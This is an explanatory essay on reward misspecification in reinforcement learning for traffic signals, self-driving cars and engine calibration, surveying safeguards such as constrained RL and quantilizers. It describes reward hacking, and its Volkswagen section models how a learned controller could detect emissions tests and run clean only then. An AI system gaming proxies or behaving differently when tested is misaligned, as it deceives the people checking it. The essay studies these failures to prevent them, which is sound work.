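Pan and colleagues varied the number of adjustable parameters in the network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task. In three of the four traffic cases, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped once the network passed a certain size. The researchers call this a phase transition. An engineer who had tested only networks below that size could not have predicted the drop by extending the trend, which is a problem for teams that try out a reward with a small network and then build the final controller with a larger one.

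They also varied how precisely the policy could control a car, by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step and changing the step's size. With a smaller step, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Finer control, which engineers usually regard as an improvement, made the outcome worse here because the reward was wrong.

The traffic results show that a better optimiser can make a harmless flaw in the reward harmful, even when the reward stays the same. They date from 2022 and do not establish a general rule about network size. The study also covered epidemics, insulin doses and an Atari game, and four of its nine flawed rewards did no harm. With one of the Atari rewards, larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true score.

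### A good correlation is not enough

Choosing a proxy that correlates with the true objective does not always prevent reward hacking. Pan and colleagues ran two versions of a policy 30 times each, one from the first 1% of training and the one that reached the highest proxy reward, and compared the proxy and true rewards. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive in both versions, though lower in the later one, and reward hacking still occurred. The exception was average speed on the merging road, where the correlation was negative.

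*Correlated Proxies* reports a clear positive correlation for the same proxy. The results probably differ because the controlled cars in this experiment behaved much like human drivers, who do not stop on a ramp to raise the average speed, so higher speeds went with shorter journey times. When the researchers then trained a policy to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and journeys took longer than with the human-like driving.

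Researchers have since used the merging road as a standard test, including for remedies in two recent papers. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), policies that maximise average speed again block the ramp. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) includes a version of the same task. The original result is therefore less likely to have been an accident of one training run, but the two papers are not independent evidence about real motorways because they use much the same simulated road.

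### Detecting a bad policy without the true reward

Engineers may rarely or never be able to measure the true objective on a real road, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies from their actions alone. Their detectors compare each new policy with a trusted one, a fairly small network that people have checked. A detector runs the new policy five times and, every ten steps, calculates how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. A policy that differs more gets a higher score.

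The researchers measured each detector by its AUROC, which is how often it gives a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. One detector averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It achieved 88.9% for wrong weights on the bottleneck road, 81.0% for wrong weights on the merging road and 74.6% for wrong scope, but only 52.7% for average speed, the reward that led policies to park cars on the ramp. A detector based on the range of the differences achieved 71.4% for average speed but only 57.1% for wrong scope.

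Even the best of these figures, 88.9%, comes from only twelve policies. The bottleneck test had nine bad policies and three acceptable ones, and the detector ranked 24 of the 27 pairs correctly. One of the researchers had decided which policies were bad by comparing their true rewards, which nobody could do on a real road.

A more basic limitation is that these detectors measure how unusual a policy is, not how harmful it is. A learned signal controller is worth installing only if it behaves differently from the plan it replaces, so a detector sensitive enough to catch every harmful difference may also reject most of the useful ones.

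### Side streets that never get a green

Traffic signals can do to a side street what the motorway policy did to the ramp. Suppose a controller makes a decision every ten seconds, its reward is minus the number of waiting vehicles, and its discount factor is 0.9. One car is waiting on the side street, no others are coming, and the main road is busy. If the car never gets a green, the total penalty is

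$$1+0.9+0.81+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

To serve the car, the controller has to stop the main road. Suppose this leaves 5 vehicles waiting after the first step, 6 after the second, 3 after the third and none after that. The penalty is 5 + (0.9 × 6) + (0.81 × 3) = 12.83, which is more than the penalty of 10 for ignoring the car, so the best policy under this reward is to leave it waiting. The result is the same ten minutes later, because a queue of one counts as one however long the driver has waited. If a second car arrives on the side street, the penalty for ignoring both rises to 20, so the controller gives them a green light.

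This is possible because the discount factor limits the total penalty for an endless wait to ten times the penalty for one step. If the penalty per step instead grew with the time each driver had already waited, serving the car would eventually become the better choice.

Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, measured this kind of starvation in a simulation of 18 junctions in Colorado Springs. The junctions had no signals, and robot cars among the human-driven ones decided whether to stop or go. The researchers recorded the longest continuous period in which the average wait on any one approach stayed above 60 seconds. Under an earlier learned policy with no fairness term in its reward, that period lasted between 270 and 437 of the 500 seconds measured, depending on the share of robot cars.

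The worst of these results came when 40% of the cars were robots. Yet the average wait in that test was 6.4 seconds, better than the 7.1 seconds under ordinary traffic signals. The neglected approach fared even worse under the signals, staying above the limit for all 500 seconds, so learning did not create the starvation. Comparing average waits would not have revealed it in either system. When Islam and Li added a penalty for unequal queues, the longest period of starvation fell at every share of robot cars.

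Starvation also affects safety. *FairSCOSCA* (2026), a paper on fairness at traffic signals, notes that drivers often see very long waits as unfair and run the red light, which leads to accidents.

### Pedestrians at a junction in Greater Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control*, compared 30 rewards on a simulation of a real junction with four roads and four pedestrian crossings. They fitted the simulated traffic to three and a half months of data from cameras at the site. For each reward, they trained ten deep Q-networks (DQNs), chose the best and tested it 100 times at each of three levels of traffic. The reward had one part for vehicles and one for pedestrians, with equal weights unless stated otherwise. These are some of the average waits in normal traffic:

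| Controller | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Delay reward | 6.4 s | 850 s |
| Delay reward, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 s | 26.2 s |
| Queue-length reward | 7.9 s | 16.5 s |
| Average-speed reward, with a term for pedestrian waits | 7.6 s | 16.3 s |
| Longest queue first, no learning | 6.9 s | 196 s |
| Actuated control | 10.6 s | 38.4 s |

The policy trained on delay gave drivers the shortest wait of any controller in the comparison. A city that judged the controllers only by drivers' waits would have chosen it.

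This policy seems never to have let pedestrians cross. Each test lasted 1,800 seconds, so pedestrians who arrived at a steady rate and waited until the end would have waited about 900 seconds on average. The reported wait is also the same, to a hundredth of a second, at all three traffic levels. If the policy had sometimes let pedestrians cross, more traffic would almost certainly have changed it.

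The designers included pedestrians' waiting time in the reward. But letting pedestrians cross meant stopping every vehicle at the junction, and the policy could extend a green indefinitely. A maximum green time alone would not have guaranteed pedestrians a chance to cross, because the policy could have kept alternating between the two main vehicle phases.

It is unclear whether this counts as reward hacking. The penalty for waiting pedestrians kept growing, so a policy that maximised the reward perfectly might have let them cross eventually. But the discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions ahead counted for only about a tenth of an immediate one. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton suggest that mixing two different measures, vehicle delay and pedestrian waiting time, may also have made learning harder.

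The longest-queue rule involves no learning, yet it neglected pedestrians, because it gave them a green only when more of them were waiting than there were vehicles in any lane. Actuated control served them much better. The best learned policies cut waits for both pedestrians and vehicles below those under actuated control, so a suitable reward can serve both. Some of the controllers from these experiments have since run real traffic at the junction. The researchers favour rewards based on average speed, which worked well without adjustment of the weights.

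### When a policy fails to learn from the right reward

Some bad results look like reward hacking even though the policy has failed to earn its reward. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a signal controller penalized for waiting time ended with waits of 320 seconds and an average of 79.8 vehicles in the queues. Another controller, rewarded for reducing waiting time from one step to the next, achieved a wait of 4.4 seconds and a queue of 13.6 vehicles.

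The two rewards have nearly the same meaning. Let W be the total waiting time at each step. The discounted sum of its reductions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(W_t-W_{t+1})=W_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}W_t$$

W₀ is the waiting time at the start, which the policy cannot change. The rest is the ordinary penalty for waiting time, multiplied by a constant. If both rewards use the same measure of waiting and the same discount factor, the same policies are best for both. In that case, the gap between 320 and 4.4 seconds must come from the training.

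One reason may be that the second reward makes the effect of a single action easier to see. If drivers have already waited a total of 2,000 seconds and a good decision saves 40, the first reward changes from −2,000 to −1,960, while the second changes from 0 to 40. But in tests by Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, pedestrians waited longer at every level of traffic when the reward was the reduction in waiting time than when it was waiting time itself, and so did drivers, except in the heaviest traffic.

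Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, found that even the true objective can be a poor reward. They wanted a signal at a simulated junction to minimise carbon dioxide emissions. A DQN trained directly on emissions stopped improving after the first simulated hour, and one trained on average speed ended with lower emissions. The training runs lasted only about thirty simulated hours, and a longer run or another algorithm might have changed the result.

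Schumacher and colleagues also tried a penalty for braking, which seems a reasonable proxy for emissions because a car that brakes has to use fuel to speed up again. The policy tended to earn more reward in the hours when emissions were higher, with a rank correlation of 0.505 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a reward meant to cut emissions, the correlation should be negative. They do not identify what behaviour caused this. The policy may have kept cars standing at red, since a stationary car does not brake but its engine keeps running.

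Among the rewards Schumacher and colleagues compared, an equally weighted combination of braking and queue length gave the lowest emissions, though neither worked well alone. Adding queue length to average speed made the result worse unless queue length had a weight close to zero. The researchers could not predict from the separate rewards which combinations would work, so a designer has to train a policy on each combination and measure the results.

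### Volkswagen's emissions software

People can also satisfy a test and miss its purpose, sometimes knowingly. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The security researcher Bruce Schneier writes in his 2021 report *The Coming AI Hackers* that the software activated the emission controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars performed better, but they emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Scientists at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on the road.

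The test was a proxy for clean air. Every car went through the same procedure, so results were comparable, and regulators relied on cars that were clean in the test also being reasonably clean on the road. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed cars that met the first condition but not the second.

Schneier argues that an AI system could cheat an emissions test, as Volkswagen's software did, without anybody intending it. A human engineer asked to maximise an engine's performance while still passing the test could not write such software without understanding that it was cheating. An optimiser has no concept of cheating, so it would not exclude this way of meeting the goal. The programmers would be happy with the results and, because neural networks are hard to interpret, might never find out how the engine achieved them.

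The same problem has occurred in a simpler machine. In 2018 a programmer trained a robot vacuum cleaner with a reward for not triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back.

### What an engine controller would need to observe

To behave like Volkswagen's software, a learned engine controller would need some information that differs between a test and ordinary driving. A controller that receives only the current engine speed and load has to choose the same settings whenever the same speed and load occur, whether in the laboratory or on the road. One with many more sensor inputs, or with a memory of the past few minutes, might be able to tell a standard test from a normal journey even if nobody had labelled either one.

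The reward would also have to make the distinction worthwhile. Suppose 10% of the training consists of tests and 90% of ordinary driving. Clean settings cost 3 points per minute in extra fuel. Dirty settings cost nothing extra, except for a penalty of 100 points per minute whenever the reward counts emissions. The average reward per minute is then:

| Policy | Reward counts emissions only in tests | Reward always counts emissions |
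|---|---|---|
| Always clean | −3 | −3 |
| Clean only in tests | −0.3 | −90.3 |
| Always dirty | −10 | −100 |

If the reward counts emissions only in tests, the policy that does best, by a wide margin, is one that runs clean only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. A policy that cannot detect a test does best by running clean all the time. If the reward always counts emissions, detecting a test brings no advantage.

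A careful team could create the dangerous combination by accident. The engine experiments at Aachen showed that researchers can measure some pollutants only with laboratory instruments. If a team combined laboratory data that included emissions with road data that recorded only fuel and torque, the reward could include a penalty of zero for the unmeasured road emissions.

A policy trained only on the official test would not learn the same strategy, because it would never encounter ordinary driving and would gain nothing by treating it differently. But even if the controller could not detect a test, the car could still pollute more on the road than in the test, because training would leave the settings poor at speeds and loads that the test rarely reaches, as it did with Kampmeier and colleagues' calibration map.

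Schneier acknowledges that an optimiser can find such a solution only if programmers have put the rules into a form a computer can use, defined a goal and provided feedback. He notes that most known examples therefore come from simulations. In a shorter essay, *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), he calls the ambiguity of most other systems a near-term defence. Engine calibration has little of this protection because the test procedure is fixed, the limits are numbers, and researchers already train policies on simulated engines.

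His worry that nobody would notice is less convincing for engines. The scientists who exposed Volkswagen compared the cars' behaviour on the road with their behaviour in the test, which they could do without understanding the software. The same comparison would work for a neural network, as long as the road tests include the conditions in which it behaves differently.

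## Writing better objectives and limiting the controller

Engineers can find many mistakes in a reward before training a controller on it or testing it on the road, by calculating the scores that a few simple journeys would get. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for rewards and applies them to published research on self-driving cars.

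### Eight checks for a driving reward

The researchers reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the people who had designed the rewards.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, mixed in with the measurement of results | 13 of 19 papers gave such hints |
| 2. Preference order | A worse journey scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
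| 3. Risk tolerance | The score allows more crashes than people would accept | All 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | Trained policies repeat a bad behaviour that earns reward | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the score | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms penalise the same harm | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repair bills are an example |
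| 7. Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits the discount factor, step length or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards they could test. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress but deducts only 0.00002 points for a wrecked car and 2 for leaving the lane. Driving 500 metres and then crashing earns about 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

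The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, but they still tolerated far too many crashes. One came from a 2018 study of cars crossing junctions. It gives 1 point for getting across, deducts 10 for a crash, and deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing is 20 metres long and takes 4 seconds. A successful crossing then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting until the run ends after 20 seconds scores −1. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving is exactly as good as waiting when

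$$0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p)=-1$$

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Five crossings plus the half crossing that ends in the crash cover about 110 metres. A policy that crashed every 120 metres would therefore score better than one that never moved.

The result depends on when the run ends as well as on the penalties. With a 60-second limit and everything else unchanged, waiting would score −3, and driving would be better even with a crash every 50 metres. To make the car wait unless it could drive 100,000 kilometres per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 points to about 9 million.

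The most cautious of the nine rewards allowed a crash about every kilometre. The printed calculation contains a wrong intermediate figure, but the reward formula gives this result. Knox and colleagues estimate that this crash rate is 2,000 times the rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers. One of the other rewards was for a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard. The calculation also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used.

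Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a policy crashes often early in training, and with a penalty of millions it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final policy is optimized for the right reward.

A reward term can also fail even when it measures something that matters. Suppose the reward is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi.

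### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping gives a policy hints by adding points for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that it can learn before a journey ends. These hints can also discourage safe behaviour. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping separated the hints from the true reward.

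In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping is safe in a limited sense. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the destination, in tens of metres. A car gains 3 points by driving 30 metres towards its destination and loses them if it drives back. If the designer instead gave a point for every 10 metres of progress, with no deduction for driving back, the car could go back and forth indefinitely and gain 3 points each time it repeated the trip.

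Over a whole journey, the gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potentials of the first and last states. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every run. The shaping therefore adds the same total to every policy's reward and does not change which policy is best.

Rewarding a signal controller for reducing waiting time, instead of penalising the waiting itself, is potential-based reward shaping, apart from a constant factor. The potential is the negative of the total waiting time.

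Under the theorem, safe shaping leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged, even if that policy is bad. It would not have stopped a car from parking on the ramp to raise the average speed.

### A limit instead of a weight

Many designers find it easier to name an acceptable level of harm than to weigh the harm against everything else. Constrained RL lets them do this. The designer keeps the reward R, measures the harm separately as a cost C, and sets a limit d:

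$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

λ is the penalty for each unit of harm. Training improves the policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the harm is above the limit or lowers it, though never below zero, if the harm is under the limit.

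Suppose a junction can run four policies. Delay is measured in vehicle-minutes per hour, and a long wait is one in which a pedestrian waits more than a minute. The designer allows an average of five long waits an hour.

| Policy | Delay | Long waits per hour | Total at price 0 | At price 2 | At price 5 | At price 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | **100** | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| B | 110 | 8 | 110 | **126** | 150 | 206 |
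| C | 125 | 4 | 125 | 133 | **145** | 173 |
| D | 160 | 1 | 160 | 162 | 165 | **172** |

With no penalty on long waits, policy A has the lowest total, and 20 pedestrians an hour have a long wait. The penalty for each long wait rises until B has a lower total than A, but B still exceeds the limit, so the penalty keeps rising. Above 3.75, C has the lowest total. C is under the limit, so the penalty falls until B has the lowest total again. The penalty settles near 3.75, meaning that allowing one more long wait an hour would save drivers a total of 3.75 minutes of delay. A council can discuss that figure more easily than a weight in a neural network's reward. The engineers who tuned ACAS X for 15 months were looking for similar penalties by hand.

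### Why an average limit protects nobody in particular

The best solution in this example is to run B a quarter of the time and C the rest, rather than C alone, because it averages exactly five long waits an hour with only 121 minutes of delay. The controller satisfies the limit, yet eight pedestrians an hour have a long wait while B is running.

The harm to one person can be much worse. Suppose the limit is an average pedestrian wait of 30 seconds. If 99 people wait 20 seconds and one waits 17 minutes, the average is

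$$\frac{99\times20+1020}{100}=30$$

Even a strict limit on accidents at each junction can allow many across a city. If each junction is allowed one crash per 100,000 hours, a city with 1,000 junctions could have about 88 crashes a year while every junction stayed within its limit.

Designers can limit the average of the worst 5% of waits, called the conditional value at risk. In the example, the worst five waits average 220 seconds, so a limit of 60 seconds would rule the policy out. This controls bad outcomes better, but it is still an average. Engineers also estimate it in a simulator, where pedestrians may behave differently from real ones. During training, the policy will break the limit until the penalty for breaking it has risen far enough. If even one violation is unacceptable, something has to block the action that would cause it, as the monitor did on the Aachen engine.

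A limit can be as badly chosen as a reward. If a controller limits how long pedestrians wait but measures each wait from the button press, it will record no violations when the button is broken, however long people wait.

### The written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a controller should take those situations into account and treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted.

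Their example is a robot that must reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer tests it in a world without lava, so the reward has no term for lava. If the robot later enters a world with lava and maximises the written reward, it drives straight through the lava. But a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the test world, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is harmless.

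The method expresses this as a probability. If w* is the true objective, the probability that a designer writes the reward w̃ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\big(\beta\times\text{true value, under }w^*,\text{ of the behaviour }\tilde w\text{ produces in the test world}\big)$$

The number β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. The program uses this formula to work out how likely each possible true objective is, given the designer's written reward. It then plans to avoid results that would be terrible under an objective that is still plausible. In the experiments, robots using this method avoided the lava, even in versions where they had no lava detector.

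The same reasoning would apply to ambulances at a junction. Suppose the designer's simulator contained no ambulances, and the written reward counts every vehicle as one. The right weight for an ambulance might be one car or a hundred, and the simulation gives no evidence about which. Giving green to 15 cars while holding the ambulance gains 14 points if the ambulance counts as one car, but loses 85 if it counts as a hundred. If both weights are equally likely, the average is a loss of 35.5 points, so the controller should let the ambulance through.

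Applying this to a city would be difficult. The list of possible objectives has to include something close to the right one, and the exact calculation requires working out the behaviour that every alternative reward would have produced. The robot could also walk around the lava, whereas a signal controller rarely has a neutral choice, because stopping traffic on one road means letting it through on another.

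The method also assumes that the test world influenced the designers' choice of reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, once the true reward is known, the proxy gives no further information about the environment. If designers worked that way, there would be less to learn from the situations they had in mind. Most engineers adjust a reward after watching what it does in a simulator, as did all eight teams that described their work to Knox and colleagues, so the assumption behind inverse reward design seems closer to practice.

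### Who decides the weights

Knowing what the designer intended doesn't settle what the designer ought to want. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers is waiting on one road, and 20 cars carrying 26 people are waiting on the other. A reward that counts vehicles gives the cars twenty times the weight of the bus, while one that counts people gives the bus more weight. Neither count includes the people who live beside the junction and breathe the exhaust, because they never pass a detector.

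Knox and colleagues suggest converting every effect into money, which would put them all in the same unit. Government agencies already do this for the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But willingness to pay depends on income, so a reward in dollars could value a rich commuter's minute more than a schoolchild's unless someone rules that out.

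A signal controller can spread waiting time more fairly across lanes with only a small increase in the average wait. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a preliminary experiment on one simulated junction with eight lanes. It compared an ordinary deep Q-network, which minimised the average wait, with a version that used a generalised Gini index, which gives extra weight to the lanes with the longest waits. Suppose one policy gives two lanes average waits of 10 and 50 seconds, and another makes both waits 32. The first policy has the lower plain average, 30 seconds against 32. If the worse lane gets two thirds of the weight, the second policy has the lower average, 32 seconds against 36.7. In the experiment, using the index raised the average wait over 20 runs from 420.72 to 427.05 simulation steps, an increase of 1.5%, and spread the waits much more evenly over the lanes.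 A single junction can't show how large the increase would be across a city.

People who want signals to be fair may disagree about what fairness means. Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, distinguish between protecting individual vehicles from extreme waits and protecting one stream of traffic from surges in another. The studies that *FairSCOSCA* reviews use other measures, including the longest delay of any vehicle, the variation in waiting times, and each driver's delay as a share of the journey. If one driver loses one minute on a five-minute trip and another loses two minutes on a fifty-minute trip, the second driver has the longer delay, but the first loses five times as large a share of the journey.

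*FairSCOSCA* builds fairness into systems like SCOOT and SCATS without a learned policy. Whether or not a system uses a learned policy, someone must decide how much weight to give each group of people, and that decision cannot be derived from traffic data. An elected council could set the weights, publish them, and require results to be reported separately for drivers, bus passengers, pedestrians and residents. A fixed rule that gives emergency vehicles priority is easier to check than a very large weight.

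### Making the controller less capable

Designers can also assume that some error in the reward will remain and limit what the controller can do with it.

Freezing the policy prevents untested changes, but a bad policy then stays in use until somebody replaces it. Existing timing plans have the same weakness. Agencies often retime their signals only every three to five years, at a cost of $3,000 to $5,000 per junction, according to Miovision (2026), a Canadian traffic technology company. A frozen policy that engineers retrained and retested every year would be more up to date than these plans.

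Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for slow strategies, such as keeping a queue just below the length at which technicians take over. But it can also do harm, because a controller that looks only a few seconds ahead never stops a busy road for one person. In the earlier example of one car on a side street, a discount factor of 0.9 made the penalty for ignoring the car slightly smaller than the penalty for serving it. With a factor of 0.99, the penalties are 100 for ignoring it and about 13.9 for serving it, so the controller serves the car. With 0.5, they are 2 and 8.75, so the car waits even longer for others to join it.

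Coarser actions and smaller networks made reward hacking less severe in Pan and colleagues' motorway experiments. Neither is guaranteed to work, because nobody knows in advance how small a network must be. Small networks are easier to verify but may miss good policies. Coarse steps in acceleration make a car jerky and may leave it unable to hold a steady gap.

Restricting a signal controller to a list of approved plans is a better kind of coarseness. If every plan gives the side street at least 12 seconds of green in each cycle, the controller cannot keep that street waiting indefinitely. US DOT, the federal transport department, describes a controller deployed in August 2025 that works roughly like this. It tracks vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, simulates the next moments of traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the best timing from the allowable plans. Time spent at the junction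 fell by about 30%. This controller searches with a model at run time, so the figure is weak evidence about learned policies, but it shows that a controller can achieve a large improvement with a short list of choices. The drawback is that an accident may call for a plan that nobody has prepared.

Restricting a controller's observations can stop it from treating some situations differently. For example, an engine controller that cannot detect an emissions test cannot change its behavior during one. But the remaining inputs often reveal what was removed. Without the steering angle, the controller could still detect a test bench on which only the driven wheels turn, because the speed sensors on the other two wheels would read zero. Having less information also makes control worse. Xu and colleagues improved a traffic-signal policy by adding planned routes to its inputs.

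A quantilizer limits how hard the controller optimises. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2016. The program starts with a collection of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Suppose it draws 200 timing plans like those that engineers have used before and chooses at random from the top 20, so q is 0.1. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the original collection. For any harm c, even one that nobody has thought of measuring, this means

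$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[c]$$

If one in 10,000 of the engineers' plans has a serious hidden fault, at most one in 1,000 of the chosen plans will have one. There is no such limit for a program that always picks the highest-scoring plan, because the fault may be what produces the high score.

The bound covers only one choice. If the controller made a separate choice at each of six decisions, a harmful sequence could become a million times as likely. The method therefore suits whole timing plans better than decisions every ten seconds. It also gives up the best plan for a good one, and it can't produce a tactic missing from the collection. For a junction that already works tolerably, that seems a reasonable trade.

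### Bounded tasks or agents

All these limits depend on narrow systems remaining good enough for people to want them. K. Eric Drexler and the essayist Gwern disagree about whether this is likely for AI in general.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues for analyzing advanced AI by what developers build and what tasks it performs, rather than picturing it as a single mind that pursues a goal. The LessWrong entry *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service in this sense as a system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, but in a passage quoted in *Comprehensive AI Services*, he treats them as one class of product among others and not as "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

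The argument is strong when applied to traffic. One program can count vehicles, another can forecast demand, a third can propose timings and a fourth can check them. Engineers can test each program against a clear specification and replace it without changing the others. The whole system could be highly capable even though no part of it has a standing goal for the city. *Reframing Superintelligence* allows for step-by-step automation that may still become thorough.

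In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues, partly for economic reasons, that systems which only give advice will lose to systems that act. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast computer can at most double the speed of the decision. As the computer improves, the reviewer corrects fewer errors, loses skill and eventually makes the decisions worse. Customers also want the result itself, such as reaching a destination rather than getting directions to it.

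Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can also choose what to learn from. A signal controller that lengthens a green light and measures the result may discover something that years of logs would never show. A system that can't act can still have influence. Navigation apps such as Waze only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that the apps change the traffic they are predicting, and sometimes make it worse.

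The economic argument against requiring human approval is convincing. No engineer can approve a decision every ten seconds, and signals have operated without it since the first vehicle detectors. But a controller can act on its own and still have one small task. The need for speed is a reason to remove the human from the ten-second decision, but not to put the whole city under one system with an open-ended goal.

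In the argument about intelligence, doing better means earning more reward, which is an advantage only if the reward is right. In the motorway experiments, better optimisers produced worse traffic. Competition is also weaker in traffic than in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, because a city with slower signals does not immediately lose residents to another city. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to remain. In traffic, that pressure probably comes mostly from suppliers competing for contracts and from agencies that are short of engineers.

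### Language models in signal operations

Language models can read an accident report, answer an engineer's question, write code and choose a signal phase. They are a good test of both positions because a general system is now available for work that used to need several narrow ones.

Miovision's product, launched in May 2026, closely fits Drexler's description. A generative AI assistant searches traffic data for junctions that perform badly. A separate genetic algorithm produces new timing plans by repeatedly varying plans and selecting among them. The agency chooses the objective, such as less delay or less fuel, and engineers review the plan before they deploy it. The company claims this makes retiming up to 50% faster.

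*EvolveSignal* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the language model even further from direct control of the junction. The model writes and improves short programs that calculate fixed signal timings, and the lights then run those timings without it. An engineer can read the program, much like the calibration map that RL produced for a diesel engine.

Other work gives the language model more to do. *Virtual Traffic Police* (Wei, Wang and Yang, 2026) adds one to an adaptive signal controller to deal with accidents and road works, where conventional methods often struggle. This weakness of narrow systems will tempt agencies to use broader ones. *CoLLMLight* (Yuan et al., 2026) has several language models cooperate across a road network. Its training reward favours good traffic flow over the whole network and penalises excessive reasoning, so even the limit on computing is a penalty that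 can be traded against traffic flow. The system outperformed existing methods on four road networks.

*Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for Gwern's view. It describes a language model trained with RL to control signals directly, and reports that the model now manages signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day, shortens average queues by over 5% and halves the operators' workload. These are the developers' own figures, and the traffic is equivalent to about three busy junctions, assuming 20,000 vehicles a day at each. That reduction in queues is modest compared with what cities claim for ordinary adaptive control. Halving the workload may appeal more to an agency, and is the kind of saving that Gwern expects to push people out of the process.

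Agencies can now buy both kinds of system, including the more cautious design, which was once only a proposal. But Drexler's boundaries have become easier to move. A small policy whose only outputs are four signal phases can do nothing else, however badly its designers chose the reward. A language model that drafts timing plans for an engineer could also send them directly to the signals if an agency changed a permission in the software.

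## What is lost between the simulator and the road

A controller with a sensible reward and a short list of permitted actions can still fail on the street because it learned its policy in a simulator. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained a controller for a single junction on 5,000 simulated hours of traffic, which would take 208 days at a real junction.

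The street can differ from the simulator in what the detectors report, in whether and when the signals carry out a request, in how traffic responds, and in what the agency wants. Al Rafi and colleagues built a benchmark, Sim2Signal, to measure how much each difference worsens performance on its own. They trained policies in one traffic simulator, CityFlow, and ran them in another, SUMO, which stood in for the street. They first adjusted the simulated vehicles until the same policy's average travel times in the two simulators differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. Then they changed SUMO in the following ways.

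| What differs | In training | In the stand-in for the street | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Correct vehicle counts | Random errors, detectors stuck at zero, a view of only 10 to 100 metres, or all three | 16 |
| Delay | Requests take effect at once | Requests take effect after 20 to 60 seconds | 4 |
| Phase order | Any phase can follow any other | The rules that US agencies use | 5 |
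| Driving | Quick starts and short gaps | Light loads, heavy loads, rain or snow | 4 |
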